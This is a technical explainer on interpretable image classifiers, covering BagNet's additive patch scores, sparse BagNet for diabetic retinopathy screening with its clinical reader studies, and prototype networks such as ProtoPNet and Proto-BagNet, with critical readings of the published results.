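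### Hiding two places at once

The overlap does not matter for edits that are far enough apart. Let d1 and d2 be two changes to an image x, separated by more than the width of a patch. No patch then contains both, so

s(x) − s(x + d1 + d2) = [s(x) − s(x + d1)] + [s(x) − s(x + d2)]

and the same holds for any number of such edits. In words, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

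Suppose BagNet-33 gives a photograph a score of 6.0 for "bicycle". A grey square over part of the front wheel changes 64 patch scores and lowers them by 9 on average, so the class score falls by 64 × 9 / 576 = 1.0. A square over part of the back wheel lowers another 64 patch scores by 4.5 on average, so the class score falls by 0.5. With both squares, the score must be exactly 4.5. In an ordinary CNN, hiding either wheel might lower the score by only 0.2 because the other wheel is enough, while hiding both lowers it by 2.5. Hiding one wheel at a time would then not show how much the wheels matter. If the two squares were only 10 pixels apart, some patches would contain parts of both, and the separate drops might not add up to the combined drop for BagNet either.

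### Accuracy and speed

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN that made deep learning popular in 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. For comparison, Karjauv reports 95.1% for a current version of ResNet-50.

The difference is larger in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists the top-1 accuracies in the table below, and Karjauv's ResNet-50 reaches 80.3%. Some of this gap probably comes from newer training methods, since Brendel and Bethge used the default settings of a standard script. The last column gives the correlation Brendel and Bethge found between each BagNet's class scores and VGG-16's.

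| Patch width (pixels) | Patch scores per class | Top-1 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 729 | 41.4% | 0.70 |
| 17 | 676 | 55.1% | 0.79 |
| 33 | 576 | 61.3% | 0.88 |

Despite their smaller filters, the BagNets were slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images a second against 570. They are slower because they shrink their feature maps less: BagNet-33 ends with a 24×24 grid of positions to compute, compared with 7×7 for ResNet-50.

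### Fingers as evidence for a fish

Brendel and Bethge ran the BagNets on ImageNet's validation images and collected the highest-scoring patches to see what counts as evidence for a class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background. People who catch a tench tend to be photographed holding it up, so fingers are a good clue to the label.

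Other classes had similar shortcuts. The BagNets identified book jackets mainly by the text on them, and so confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer. The main clue for "groom" was the line where a suit meets the neck, which also occurs in many other classes. The maps also helped explain some errors. The model labeled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the green edges of cucumber pieces looked like an apple's.

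This is stronger evidence than a heatmap from an ordinary CNN, because the score of a patch that contains only fingers cannot depend on a fish elsewhere in the picture. The network may still be responding to skin colour next to green rather than to fingers. Editing the patch and recomputing its score could test this.

The galleries also show only extreme cases. BagNet-33 computes nearly 29 million patch scores per class across the 50,000 validation images, and Brendel and Bethge display only the top seven patches from correct images and the top seven from incorrect ones. In another experiment, they replaced each patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. The number of patches that favour a class therefore matters more than the exact strength of each, and typical supporting patches may be less striking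 than those in the galleries.

### Can a person take in 576 numbers?

A complete account of one BagNet-33 prediction contains 576 patch scores for each of 1,000 classes. People can only view these scores as heatmaps, and they usually view heatmaps for only a few classes.

In a further task, Kim and colleagues tested whether this works by showing participants BagNet's heatmaps for four classes and asking which class the model had predicted. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest total, so participants only had to pick the reddest map. On bird photographs, they succeeded 50% of the time when the model's prediction was right and 30% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. On ImageNet, they succeeded just under half and about a third of the time, respectively. Participants did better on the birds with Grad-CAM's heatmaps (69% and 54%), even though the predicted class's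 Grad-CAM map is not guaranteed to have the largest total.

Kim and colleagues conclude that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look too similar to the human eye. This may be partly due to how the maps are displayed. Because the scores add up, subtracting the runner-up's map from the winning class's map shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the winner's lead. Participants did not see such difference maps, so it is unknown whether they would help.

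The maps also did not make people sceptical enough of incorrect predictions. When participants saw a single ImageNet prediction with its BagNet map, they believed 66% of the correct predictions and 64% of the incorrect ones.

### What the average discards

BagNet averages the scores of its patches, so it ignores how they are arranged. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. The model can use the shape of anything that fits within 33 pixels, about a seventh of the image's width, but not the outline of a larger object. It also cannot use context from outside a patch, so two identical yellow patches get the same score even if one is a beak and the other a leaf.

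Experiments confirm the loss of global shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), BagNet-17 classified shapes less well than textures on two sets of test images. Doshi and colleagues devised a stricter test with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make 16 square tiles that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model passes only if it picks the correct category, out of nine, for both pictures, so guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 scored 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5%. Some of the models' patches cross the seams between tiles, where the two pictures differ, but this hardly helped.

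Averaging also puts small objects at a disadvantage. Suppose a bird fills 20 of the 576 patches, each of which scores 15 for its species, and every other patch scores −0.5. The class score is (300 − 278)/576, or about 0.04, so a class such as "lakeside" that gets 1 from every patch wins easily. Ordinary CNNs that end in an average share this weakness. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they defeat standard classifiers, Karjauv found that ResNet-50's final answer was right for only 7.2% of images, although the correct class came first somewhere in its grid for 38.9%. (With dozens of positions, some of those hits may be luck.)

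These losses matter more for some tasks than for others. Images of tree bark show mostly surface pattern. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) reports 94.9% accuracy when a classifier combined its results over large patches, against 91.9% when it processed each photograph whole. Part of the difference arose because the whole photographs had to be shrunk, which blurred the bark. Brendel and Bethge suggested also using the design on medical images, and Sparse BagNet later applied it to screening for diabetic eye disease.

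### Do ordinary CNNs decide in the same way?

Brendel and Bethge also claimed that many ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet classify images at least partly like BagNet, by adding up many weak local clues. If this were true, much of the simple explanation of BagNet's decisions would also apply to networks not designed to be separable.

They also tested whether the additivity equation holds for ordinary networks. They divided each image into squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They covered each selected square with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the joint effect correlated well with the sum of the separate effects once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between squares. Correlation is a lenient measure of additivity, because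 it would be perfect even if the joint effect were always twice the sum.

They also scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which generates a new picture with the same overall feature statistics as the original but doesn't keep the objects intact. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures much harder to recognize. However, the algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden features, so it tends to preserve whatever that network measures. It also doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, so the result provides little evidence about them.

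A third experiment used BagNet's maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 rated highest, about 13% of the image, reduced ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.29. Hiding the squares chosen by four post-hoc methods reduced it only to between 0.38 and 0.55, even though those methods had full access to ResNet-50. The two networks evidently depend on the same parts of the image, but they may use them differently, since an eye can be evidence by itself or as part of a face.

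BagNet's accuracy shows that local features are sufficient to classify many ImageNet photographs, but it does not show that they are necessary. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) makes this distinction. A network could do well with local features and still use global shape when it is available.

A better-known experiment seemed to show that CNNs do neglect shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested them on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while the CNNs mostly named the texture. The paper cites BagNet for a possible reason. If local texture is enough to do well on ImageNet, training does little to make a network learn shape.

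Later researchers found faults in these pictures that make them a poor measure of a preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the added texture covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal, and often included fragments of outline. The human participants had answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. In a user study for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people recognised 73% of the shapes in the older test but only 29% of the textures. With clearer test images, which people recognised far more often, ImageNet-trained CNNs still favoured texture, averaging 63% on textures and 46% on shapes.

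Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut images into tiles and shuffled the tiles to destroy shape, or smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images. CLIP is a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of an image, trained on images paired with captions.

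| | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. This contradicts the 2018 paper more than Brendel and Bethge's claim, which is about how local the evidence is. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the tiles of a 3×3 grid, each about 75 pixels wide, were shuffled, so it depended little on the overall arrangement. Tiles in the 6×6 grid are only 37 pixels wide. Nearly every 33-pixel patch would cross a seam between them, so BagNet-33 would probably do badly on this test too. The line between shape and texture is also not sharp. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus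 Kriegeskorte describes texture as shape on a fine scale.

The anagram test measures the use of arrangement more directly. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, about three times as much as BagNet-33 but far below people, which fits the view that ResNet-50 is partly a bag-of-features model. *Shape or Texture* (2021) found that ResNet-50 has far more neurons encoding texture than shape, which fits the same view. The paper also found that deeper networks encode more shape, which agrees with the stronger interactions Brendel and Bethge saw in them.

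The claim often fails for newer models. SigLIP, another transformer trained on images and text, scored 77.8% on the anagrams. A transformer of the same size trained only on labelled images scored 23.6%, although the two had similar ImageNet accuracy, at 75.0% and 76.4%. Doshi and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, which scored 61.1%. Its anagram score fell sharply when they let its middle layers exchange information only between nearby patches. A sum of local scores therefore could not match DINOv2 on the anagrams.

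Training seems to matter as much as architecture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still favoured texture when it conflicted with shape, but training with language moved them towards shape. ImageNet accuracy does not show which strategy a network has learned. BagNet's patch scores therefore reliably explain BagNet's own answers, but further tests are needed before using them to explain another classifier that gives the same answers.

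## Sparse BagNet: patch scores in screening for diabetic eye disease

BagNet ignores how the parts of a large object fit together, but this hardly matters if the evidence for a class is smaller than one patch. This is true of early diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. At this stage, fundus images, which are photographs of the back of the eye, show microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), spots of blood and pale deposits called exudates. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, adapted BagNet to detect these lesions and called the result sparse BagNet. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested it on images from several countries and asked ophthalmologists to use it.

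### Why patches suit early retinopathy

Doctors grade retinopathy on a scale from 0 to 4: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Mild disease usually causes no symptoms, and even experienced ophthalmologists find it hard to detect. The lesions are scattered over the retina, and a few of them are enough for a diagnosis, so a classifier loses little by ignoring their arrangement.

The images measure 512×512 pixels, and BagNet-33 would divide each into 60 × 60 = 3,600 overlapping patches, 33 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels apart. A very small lesion falls inside about 16 of them, but the original BagNet also scores the other 3,584. If each of these gets a score of only 0.05, together they add 179 points to the total, about as much as 16 lesion patches scoring 11 each. The map would still be exact, but a doctor who checked only the lesion would have checked about half of the evidence.

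In 2023, Djoumessi and colleagues found that BagNet's maps of the retina were full of positive and negative scores, many of them in places of no clinical interest.

### A penalty on the evidence map

Sparse BagNet computes its evidence map in a layer of its own, a 1×1 convolution with one output per class, before averaging. This leaves the class scores unchanged, but training can now act on the map directly. The loss for one image is

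loss = CE + λ Σ |A_ijc|

where CE is the cross-entropy and A_ijc is the score of the patch in row i and column j for class c. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the patch scores regardless of sign. Its weight λ trades accuracy against sparsity. With λ = 0 the model is an ordinary, "dense" BagNet, and as λ grows, more patch scores shrink towards zero and the classifier has less evidence to work with.

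In the first experiments λ was 0.00005. Even a value this small can matter, because the penalty has 7,200 terms, one per class for each of 3,600 patches. If their average size were 1, the penalty would be 0.36, about the same as the cross-entropy when the network gives the correct class a probability of 70%.

The L1 penalty pulls every score toward zero with the same force, however small the score is. A penalty on the squared scores would pull less as a score shrank, so many small scores would remain.

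If all the scores have the same sign, the penalty for a given total is the same whether it comes from few patches or many. Ten patches scoring 6 and sixty patches scoring 1 both total 60, and both incur a penalty of 60λ. The penalty is larger when positive and negative scores partly cancel: sixty patches scoring 3 and forty scoring −3 also total 60, but their penalty is 300λ. The scores are probably concentrated on lesions because healthy tissue looks much the same in diseased and healthy eyes. A positive score for such tissue would add to the penalty on nearly every image and push healthy eyes towards the wrong class.

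Djoumessi and colleagues chose λ by hand, taking the largest value that did not reduce performance too much on a validation set. They suggest that a manufacturer could instead set the minimum performance a clinic needs and then choose the largest λ that meets it.

### What the penalty costs and buys

The first test was to distinguish moderate or worse disease, which calls for a referral, from mild or no disease. Sensitivity is the share of eyes needing referral that the model detects, and specificity is the share of the other eyes that it correctly classifies as not needing one.

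| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.960 | 81.0% | 99.3% |
| Dense BagNet | 0.957 | 77.9% | 99.1% |
| Sparse BagNet | 0.937 | 75.0% | 100% |

Restricting the network to patches lowered the AUC by only 0.003, and the penalty lowered it by another 0.020. The penalty also accounts for most of the gain in legibility. On 15 images in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions, 21.9% of the dense model's positive patches contained a lesion, against 79.1% of the sparse model's. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the sparse model's apparent mistakes, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. (By then she knew that the model had flagged them, which may have influenced her.)

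The sparse maps still contain non-zero scores outside the lesions. In diseased eyes, only 37.4% of the non-zero scores favoured disease, up from 14.5% in the dense model. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute the low share to the large area of healthy retina in a diseased eye. The design also requires some evidence of health, because the class scores are averages of the maps. If both maps were all zeros, each class would get a probability of 50%, and the model could not classify the eye as healthy.

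### Accuracy on eleven datasets

The task in the 2025 study was harder because even mild disease counted as disease. The images came from a Californian screening programme and are publicly available through a Kaggle competition. After an automatic filter removed poor-quality photographs, 45,923 remained. Djoumessi and colleagues trained sparse BagNet on 34,350 of these and tested it on 6,956, keeping all images of the same person in the same group. They then applied it without retraining to ten datasets from other sources and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained in the same way.

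| Dataset | Images | Accuracy, sparse BagNet | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | AUC, sparse BagNet | AUC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (internal) | 6,956 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| IDRiD, India | 512 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 0.879 | 0.864 |
| E-Ophtha, France | 434 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| FGA-DR, UAE | 1,841 | 79.9% | 76.3% | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| DIARETDB1, Finland | 89 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 0.931 | 0.811 |
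| DDR, China | 12,513 | 82.5% | 88.7% | 0.926 | 0.963 |
| DR2, Brazil | 445 | 87.9% | 87.6% | 0.922 | 0.866 |
| APTOS, India | 3,662 | 97.3% | 94.9% | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| FCM-UNA, Paraguay | 757 | 77.3% | 87.7% | 0.936 | 0.967 |
| Messidor-1, France | 1,200 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Messidor-2, France | 1,744 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 0.876 | 0.925 |

On the internal test, sparse BagNet and ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point. But most of those eyes are healthy, so a model that labeled every eye healthy would be right 74% of the time. The gap in AUC is clearer. Sparse BagNet detected 70.9% of the 1,838 diseased eyes and ResNet-50 detected 76.5%, a difference of about 100 eyes. Sparse BagNet also raised about 50 fewer false alarms.

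On the external datasets, each model had the higher accuracy five times. Sparse BagNet was ahead on IDRiD, FGA-DR, DIARETDB1, DR2 and APTOS, and ResNet-50 on the other five. In AUC, ResNet-50 led on six and sparse BagNet on four. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. The 95% intervals for AUC are clearly apart on DDR, FCM-UNA and Messidor-2, where ResNet-50 did better, and on APTOS, where sparse BagNet did. (For E-Ophtha the published intervals are a copy of those for IDRiD, so they cannot settle anything.)

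Djoumessi and colleagues describe the two models as comparable and report no significant trade-off between performance and interpretability. The models are roughly comparable, but the AUCs on the internal test and the largest external dataset suggest a small real loss in performance.

Some of the low accuracies are due more to the cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased" than to the patches. On FCM-UNA, sparse BagNet missed 30% of the diseased eyes and wrongly flagged only 1% of the healthy ones. Its AUC of 0.936 means it ranked the images well, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more cases. Djoumessi and colleagues, however, attribute the low accuracy to the poor quality of most photographs in that dataset.

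### Do the highlighted patches contain lesions?

A doctor is unlikely to study 3,600 patch scores, so Sparse BagNet displays patch-sized boxes around the places with the strongest evidence of disease. To test these boxes, Djoumessi and colleagues counted how many contained a marked lesion. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 of the internal test images, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate disease. Five of the external datasets already had such marks.

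For comparison, the researchers drew boxes from ResNet-50 heatmaps. Their main post-hoc method, guided backpropagation, traces the output back to the pixels and keeps only the positive signals along the way. It had done well in an earlier test on retinal images.

| Dataset | Sparse BagNet | Guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 94.1% | 65.6% |
| IDRiD | 80.4% | 14.0% |
| E-Ophtha | 65.6% | 3.0% |
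| FGA-DR | 87.2% | 33.6% |
| DIARETDB1 | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| DDR | 96.5% | 24.9% |

The paper reports 96.0% for its own model on the Kaggle images in the abstract and main text, but 94.1% in the table and the comparison with guided backpropagation. The figure for E-Ophtha also differs between the table's caption (66.4%) and the table itself (65.6%). The most likely explanation is that the team repeated the calculation when it added the comparison and left the older numbers in parts of the text. The 94.1% figure is the one to compare with 65.6%. The difference between 96.0% and 94.1% is too small to affect any conclusion.

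Overall, the boxes contained a lesion 96.0% of the time, but the rate was 97.0% in moderate disease and only 78.3% in mild disease. These figures imply that only about one box in twenty came from a mild case. The overall figure therefore almost entirely reflects results for moderate disease, although the purpose of the study was early detection.

The result also depends on what counts as a lesion. The three ophthalmologists often disagreed, and a lesion counted if any one of them marked it. If only lesions marked by all three count, the share falls to about 55%. Boxes placed at random hit a lesion about 10% of the time, so the model does far better than chance by either standard. On E-Ophtha the labels could be too strict, because the annotators had marked only microaneurysms and exudates, so a box around a haemorrhage could count as a miss.

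The model can miss lesions even if a high share of its boxes are correct. It shows at most twelve boxes per image, and Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure how many lesions it left out.

The comparison with guided backpropagation changes both the network and the method of explanation. On E-Ophtha, ResNet-50 classified the images more accurately than sparse BagNet, but only 3% of ResNet-50's boxes contained a marked lesion. It is unclear from the boxes alone whether it relied on other signs of disease or the heatmap failed to show what it relied on. Sparse BagNet avoids this doubt because each box marks a patch whose score went directly into the result. The zero on DIARETDB1 is odd, since even random boxes should contain some lesions, and may reflect a fault in how the boxes were drawn from the heatmaps.

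The boxes were also informative when the model was wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 images that the model had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. Most of the boxes contained real abnormalities, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis. Some showed something else, such as cloudy spots in the fluid of the eye. In a few cases the two clinicians disagreed about whether the eye was diseased, so some of the reference labels may be wrong.

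### Six ophthalmologists, with and without the boxes

The team ran a reader study to find out whether any of this helps doctors. Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience each completed three tasks, in which they had to decide only whether the eye in each image was diseased. They judged the images unaided in the first task, saw the model's prediction and its confidence in the second, and also saw up to twelve boxes in the third. Each task had 60 images, 20 of them healthy, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease.

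| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The prediction alone raised accuracy by 14.7 points, which is highly significant. The boxes added 2.8 points, or about ten correct answers out of 360, which is not significant. The difference between the first and last columns is therefore 17.5 points for all images together, although Djoumessi and colleagues give 17.5% in their introduction as the gain for mild disease. More than four fifths of this gain came from the prediction, which a black-box model could have supplied just as well.

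The boxes may have done more for mild disease, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.3%. Compared with unaided reading, only the version with boxes made a significant difference (p = 0.0003, against p = 0.096 for the prediction alone), and the paper concludes that the explanations were most effective for difficult decisions. But when the two versions are compared directly, the difference is not significant (p = 0.13). Boxes could plausibly help here, because a reader who has overlooked a single microaneurysm can see it once a box surrounds it, but a study with six readers is too small to confirm this.

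For images that the model classified correctly, the paper reports that the boxes had a significant added effect on accuracy (p < 0.0001). This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The boxes made almost no difference on the images the model got wrong, so nearly all of the ten or so extra correct answers must be among the 270 answers on the images it got right. A gain of about four percentage points in a sample of that size would not normally produce such a small p-value.

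The pattern was reversed for speed, as the prediction saved no time but the boxes cut about four seconds per image, a significant reduction of roughly a quarter. Readers had a whole retina to search with a digital magnifier, and the boxes showed them where to start. The paper doesn't mention randomising the order of the tasks, and if everyone did them in the same order, practice could explain part of the saving. However, practice should also have made the second task faster than the first, and it did not. Readers were no more confident in their answers with the boxes, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.8 unaided.

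An earlier and larger study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), similarly separated the effect of predictions from that of explanations. Nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 images each, and the heatmaps came from a post-hoc method. According to a summary by the news site Ophthalmology 360, sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 79% unaided, 88% with the model's grades and 89% with grades and heatmap. The heatmap improved accuracy on diseased eyes but reduced it on healthy ones. In the Tübingen study, accuracy on healthy eyes was also slightly lower with the boxes, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Assistance made the readers slower in the 2019 study but not in the Tübingen study. A few small boxes may be quicker to check than a heatmap, but the studies differ in too many other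 ways to be sure that this is the reason.

### How far the reader study can be trusted

Three of the six readers had co-written the paper and had also marked the lesions for the localisation test. They did not know the correct answers, but they knew the model and had an interest in its success. Outside readers might have trusted the boxes less or spent longer on them.

The choice of images matters even more. For each grade, Djoumessi and colleagues picked 15 images that the model had classified correctly and 5 that it had misclassified, which fixed its accuracy at 75%, compared with 90.6% on the full test set. A reader who copied every prediction would have scored 75%, almost the same as the 75.8% that the readers achieved with predictions alone. Because two thirds of the images showed disease, a reader who called every eye diseased would have scored 67%, better than the ophthalmologists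 did unaided. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a real clinic, where most eyes are healthy and doctors can consult the patient's records.

Because the study deliberately included misclassified images, it could test whether wrong predictions mislead doctors, as they had in earlier studies of other systems. Djoumessi and colleagues found no such harm. But the readers gave only 90 answers per task on these images, so a drop of several points could have gone unnoticed. The statistical analysis also ignored which reader gave which answer. Answers from the same reader tend to be correlated, so treating 360 answers from six readers as independent probably made the reported margins of error too narrow.

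### Where patches and lesions do not match

Djoumessi and colleagues name large lesions as a limit of the design. In 2023, they also trained the model to distinguish all five grades. Its overall accuracy was 85.0%, close to ResNet-50's 86.2%, but it recognised no severe cases and classified 95% of them as moderate. It recognised 22% of proliferative cases and classified 70% as moderate. Patients with these two grades are at the greatest risk, but their images make up only about 4% of the total, so these errors barely affect the overall accuracy.

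The paper attributes this to the architecture, which was not designed for the larger lesions of advanced disease. This can be only part of the reason, because the dense BagNet uses patches of the same size and recognised 52% of the severe cases and 43% of the proliferative ones. The main difference between the two models is the penalty. A large lesion covers many patches, and each may contain only weak evidence, which the penalty tends to remove. The severe grades are also rare, so evidence that only they require does little to reduce the training loss relative to the penalty it adds. A smaller λ might therefore recover some of these cases, but the maps would be busier. Later designs such as Proto-BagNet and a CNN-transformer hybrid instead add prototypes or wider context to the patch scores.

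*Soft-CAM* (2025) puts the same kind of evidence layer, with a penalty, into standard CNNs. Their large receptive fields suit large lesions better, but a score in their maps no longer depends on one small patch alone.

### A second eye disease, and no clinical trial yet

Epiretinal membrane is a thin layer of tissue that grows over the retina and can distort vision. Doctors look for it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to produce a cross-sectional image of the retina. The Tübingen group first used black-box networks to detect it. In *Interpretable detection of epiretinal membrane from optical coherence tomography*, Ayhan, Neubauer and colleagues (2024) trained a set of these networks on 11,061 OCT images and explained the results with guided backpropagation.

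Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane*, replaced this with a sparse BagNet. It performed as well as a comparable black-box model, worked on images from an external source, and could predict related changes in the retina at the same time. The design therefore works for more than scattered spots, since a membrane can be more than a millimetre long. Patches may still be enough because a short stretch of membrane is recognisable by itself.

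Ophthalmologists in a user study found that the explanations matched clinical expertise. That makes the explanations plausible, but testing whether they improve diagnosis would require comparing doctors' decisions with and without them.

No later clinical test of sparse BagNet seems to have appeared. In IRCAI's *Interpretable AI for Safer and Faster Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025), a listing by a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, the Tübingen group was still looking for funding and customers. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three competing systems already cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The first was cleared in 2018 after a prospective trial with 900 patients in primary care, in which it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly classified 90.7% of the others. At the same grade boundary, sparse BagNet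 detected 75.0% with no false positives, but it was tested on stored photographs that had already passed a quality filter.

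## Proto-BagNet and a CNN-transformer hybrid: prototypes and wider context

A sparse BagNet map shows where the evidence of disease lies, but not what kind of evidence it is. A high score could come from a microaneurysm, an exudate or a speck of dirt on the lens. The model also scores each patch without context, which is a problem when a lesion is larger than the patch. Two later models from the Tübingen group each address one of these limitations. Proto-BagNet compares patches with stored examples, and a CNN-transformer hybrid combines information from different patches before scoring them.

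### Classifying by resemblance

Proto-BagNet's use of examples comes from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. They wanted a classifier that works roughly like a birdwatcher, who might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by noticing that its head looks like that of others of its species.

ProtoPNet starts with a standard CNN, which turns a 224-pixel photograph into a 7×7 grid of feature vectors, each a list of 128 to 512 numbers. The network also stores ten vectors of the same length for every class, called prototypes. It computes the distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 grid positions, and converts it into a similarity:

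similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps the similarity at the best-matching position and discards the other 48. The class score is a weighted sum of these maxima. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a head prototype and its wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype.

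Training has three stages. The first trains the CNN and the prototypes together, with extra loss terms that pull at least one position in each image towards a prototype of the correct class and push all positions away from the prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so that a person can look at the photograph it came from. The third adjusts the weights in the sum and drives those linking a prototype to other classes towards zero.

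On cropped photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below that of the same CNN without prototypes to 2.9 points above it. These figures may be slightly optimistic because, as Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) report in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, the original code used accuracy on the test images to guide training.

The score is a sum over prototypes, but not over locations. If a photograph showed two identical woodpecker heads, hiding one would hardly change the score, because the other would still provide the best match, but hiding both would lower it. BagNet avoids this interaction between locations by averaging over them.

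### Does this really look like that?

ProtoPNet compares image patches by their features, which can be similar even when the patches look different to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by adding imperceptible noise to bird photographs. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head, but still named the species correctly.

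Two images that look nearly the same to people can also get very different similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on photographs of birds, with heavy JPEG compression applied to half of the species. When they showed a network the uncompressed version of a test photograph from one of those species, the similarities dropped sharply. The network had learned to use compression artefacts as a clue, but its explanation still pointed to parts of the bird. The first experiment required a deliberate attack, but the second could happen by accident when training images come from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more worrying in medicine, where people cannot spot an absurd match as easily as they can with birds.

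Even a sensible match does not show whether the network compared colour, shape or texture. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on such networks, still lists this ambiguity among the open problems.

It is also unclear how much of the image a "part" covers. To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7×7 similarity map and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. But Carmichael and colleagues point out that in most prototype networks, each position in the map can depend on every pixel of the image. The smallest average receptive field they found among the earlier models covered about 70% of the image.

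Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. They altered only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would most weaken the match inside it. ProtoPNet's strongest similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. As a remedy, they hid random parts of the training images and penalised the network if its similarity map changed when only the boxed region remained visible. The same attack then reduced the similarity by 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. However, the network can still use pixels outside the box, and a different attack might exploit this.

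Carmichael and colleagues instead restricted the receptive field itself by taking features from earlier layers or shallower networks. This has drawbacks, as their results on uncropped bird photographs show.

| Average receptive field (share of image) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.7% | 75.3% |
| 22.8% | 77.1% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

The networks also differ in depth and design, so the receptive field may not account for the whole difference.

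### Proto-BagNet: prototypes 33 pixels wide

Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, used BagNet-33 to compute the features. Each prototype corresponds to a 33×33 patch of a training image, and each match to a patch of the same size in the new image. With ResNet-50, the receptive field would be 427 pixels wide in a scan of 496 pixels.

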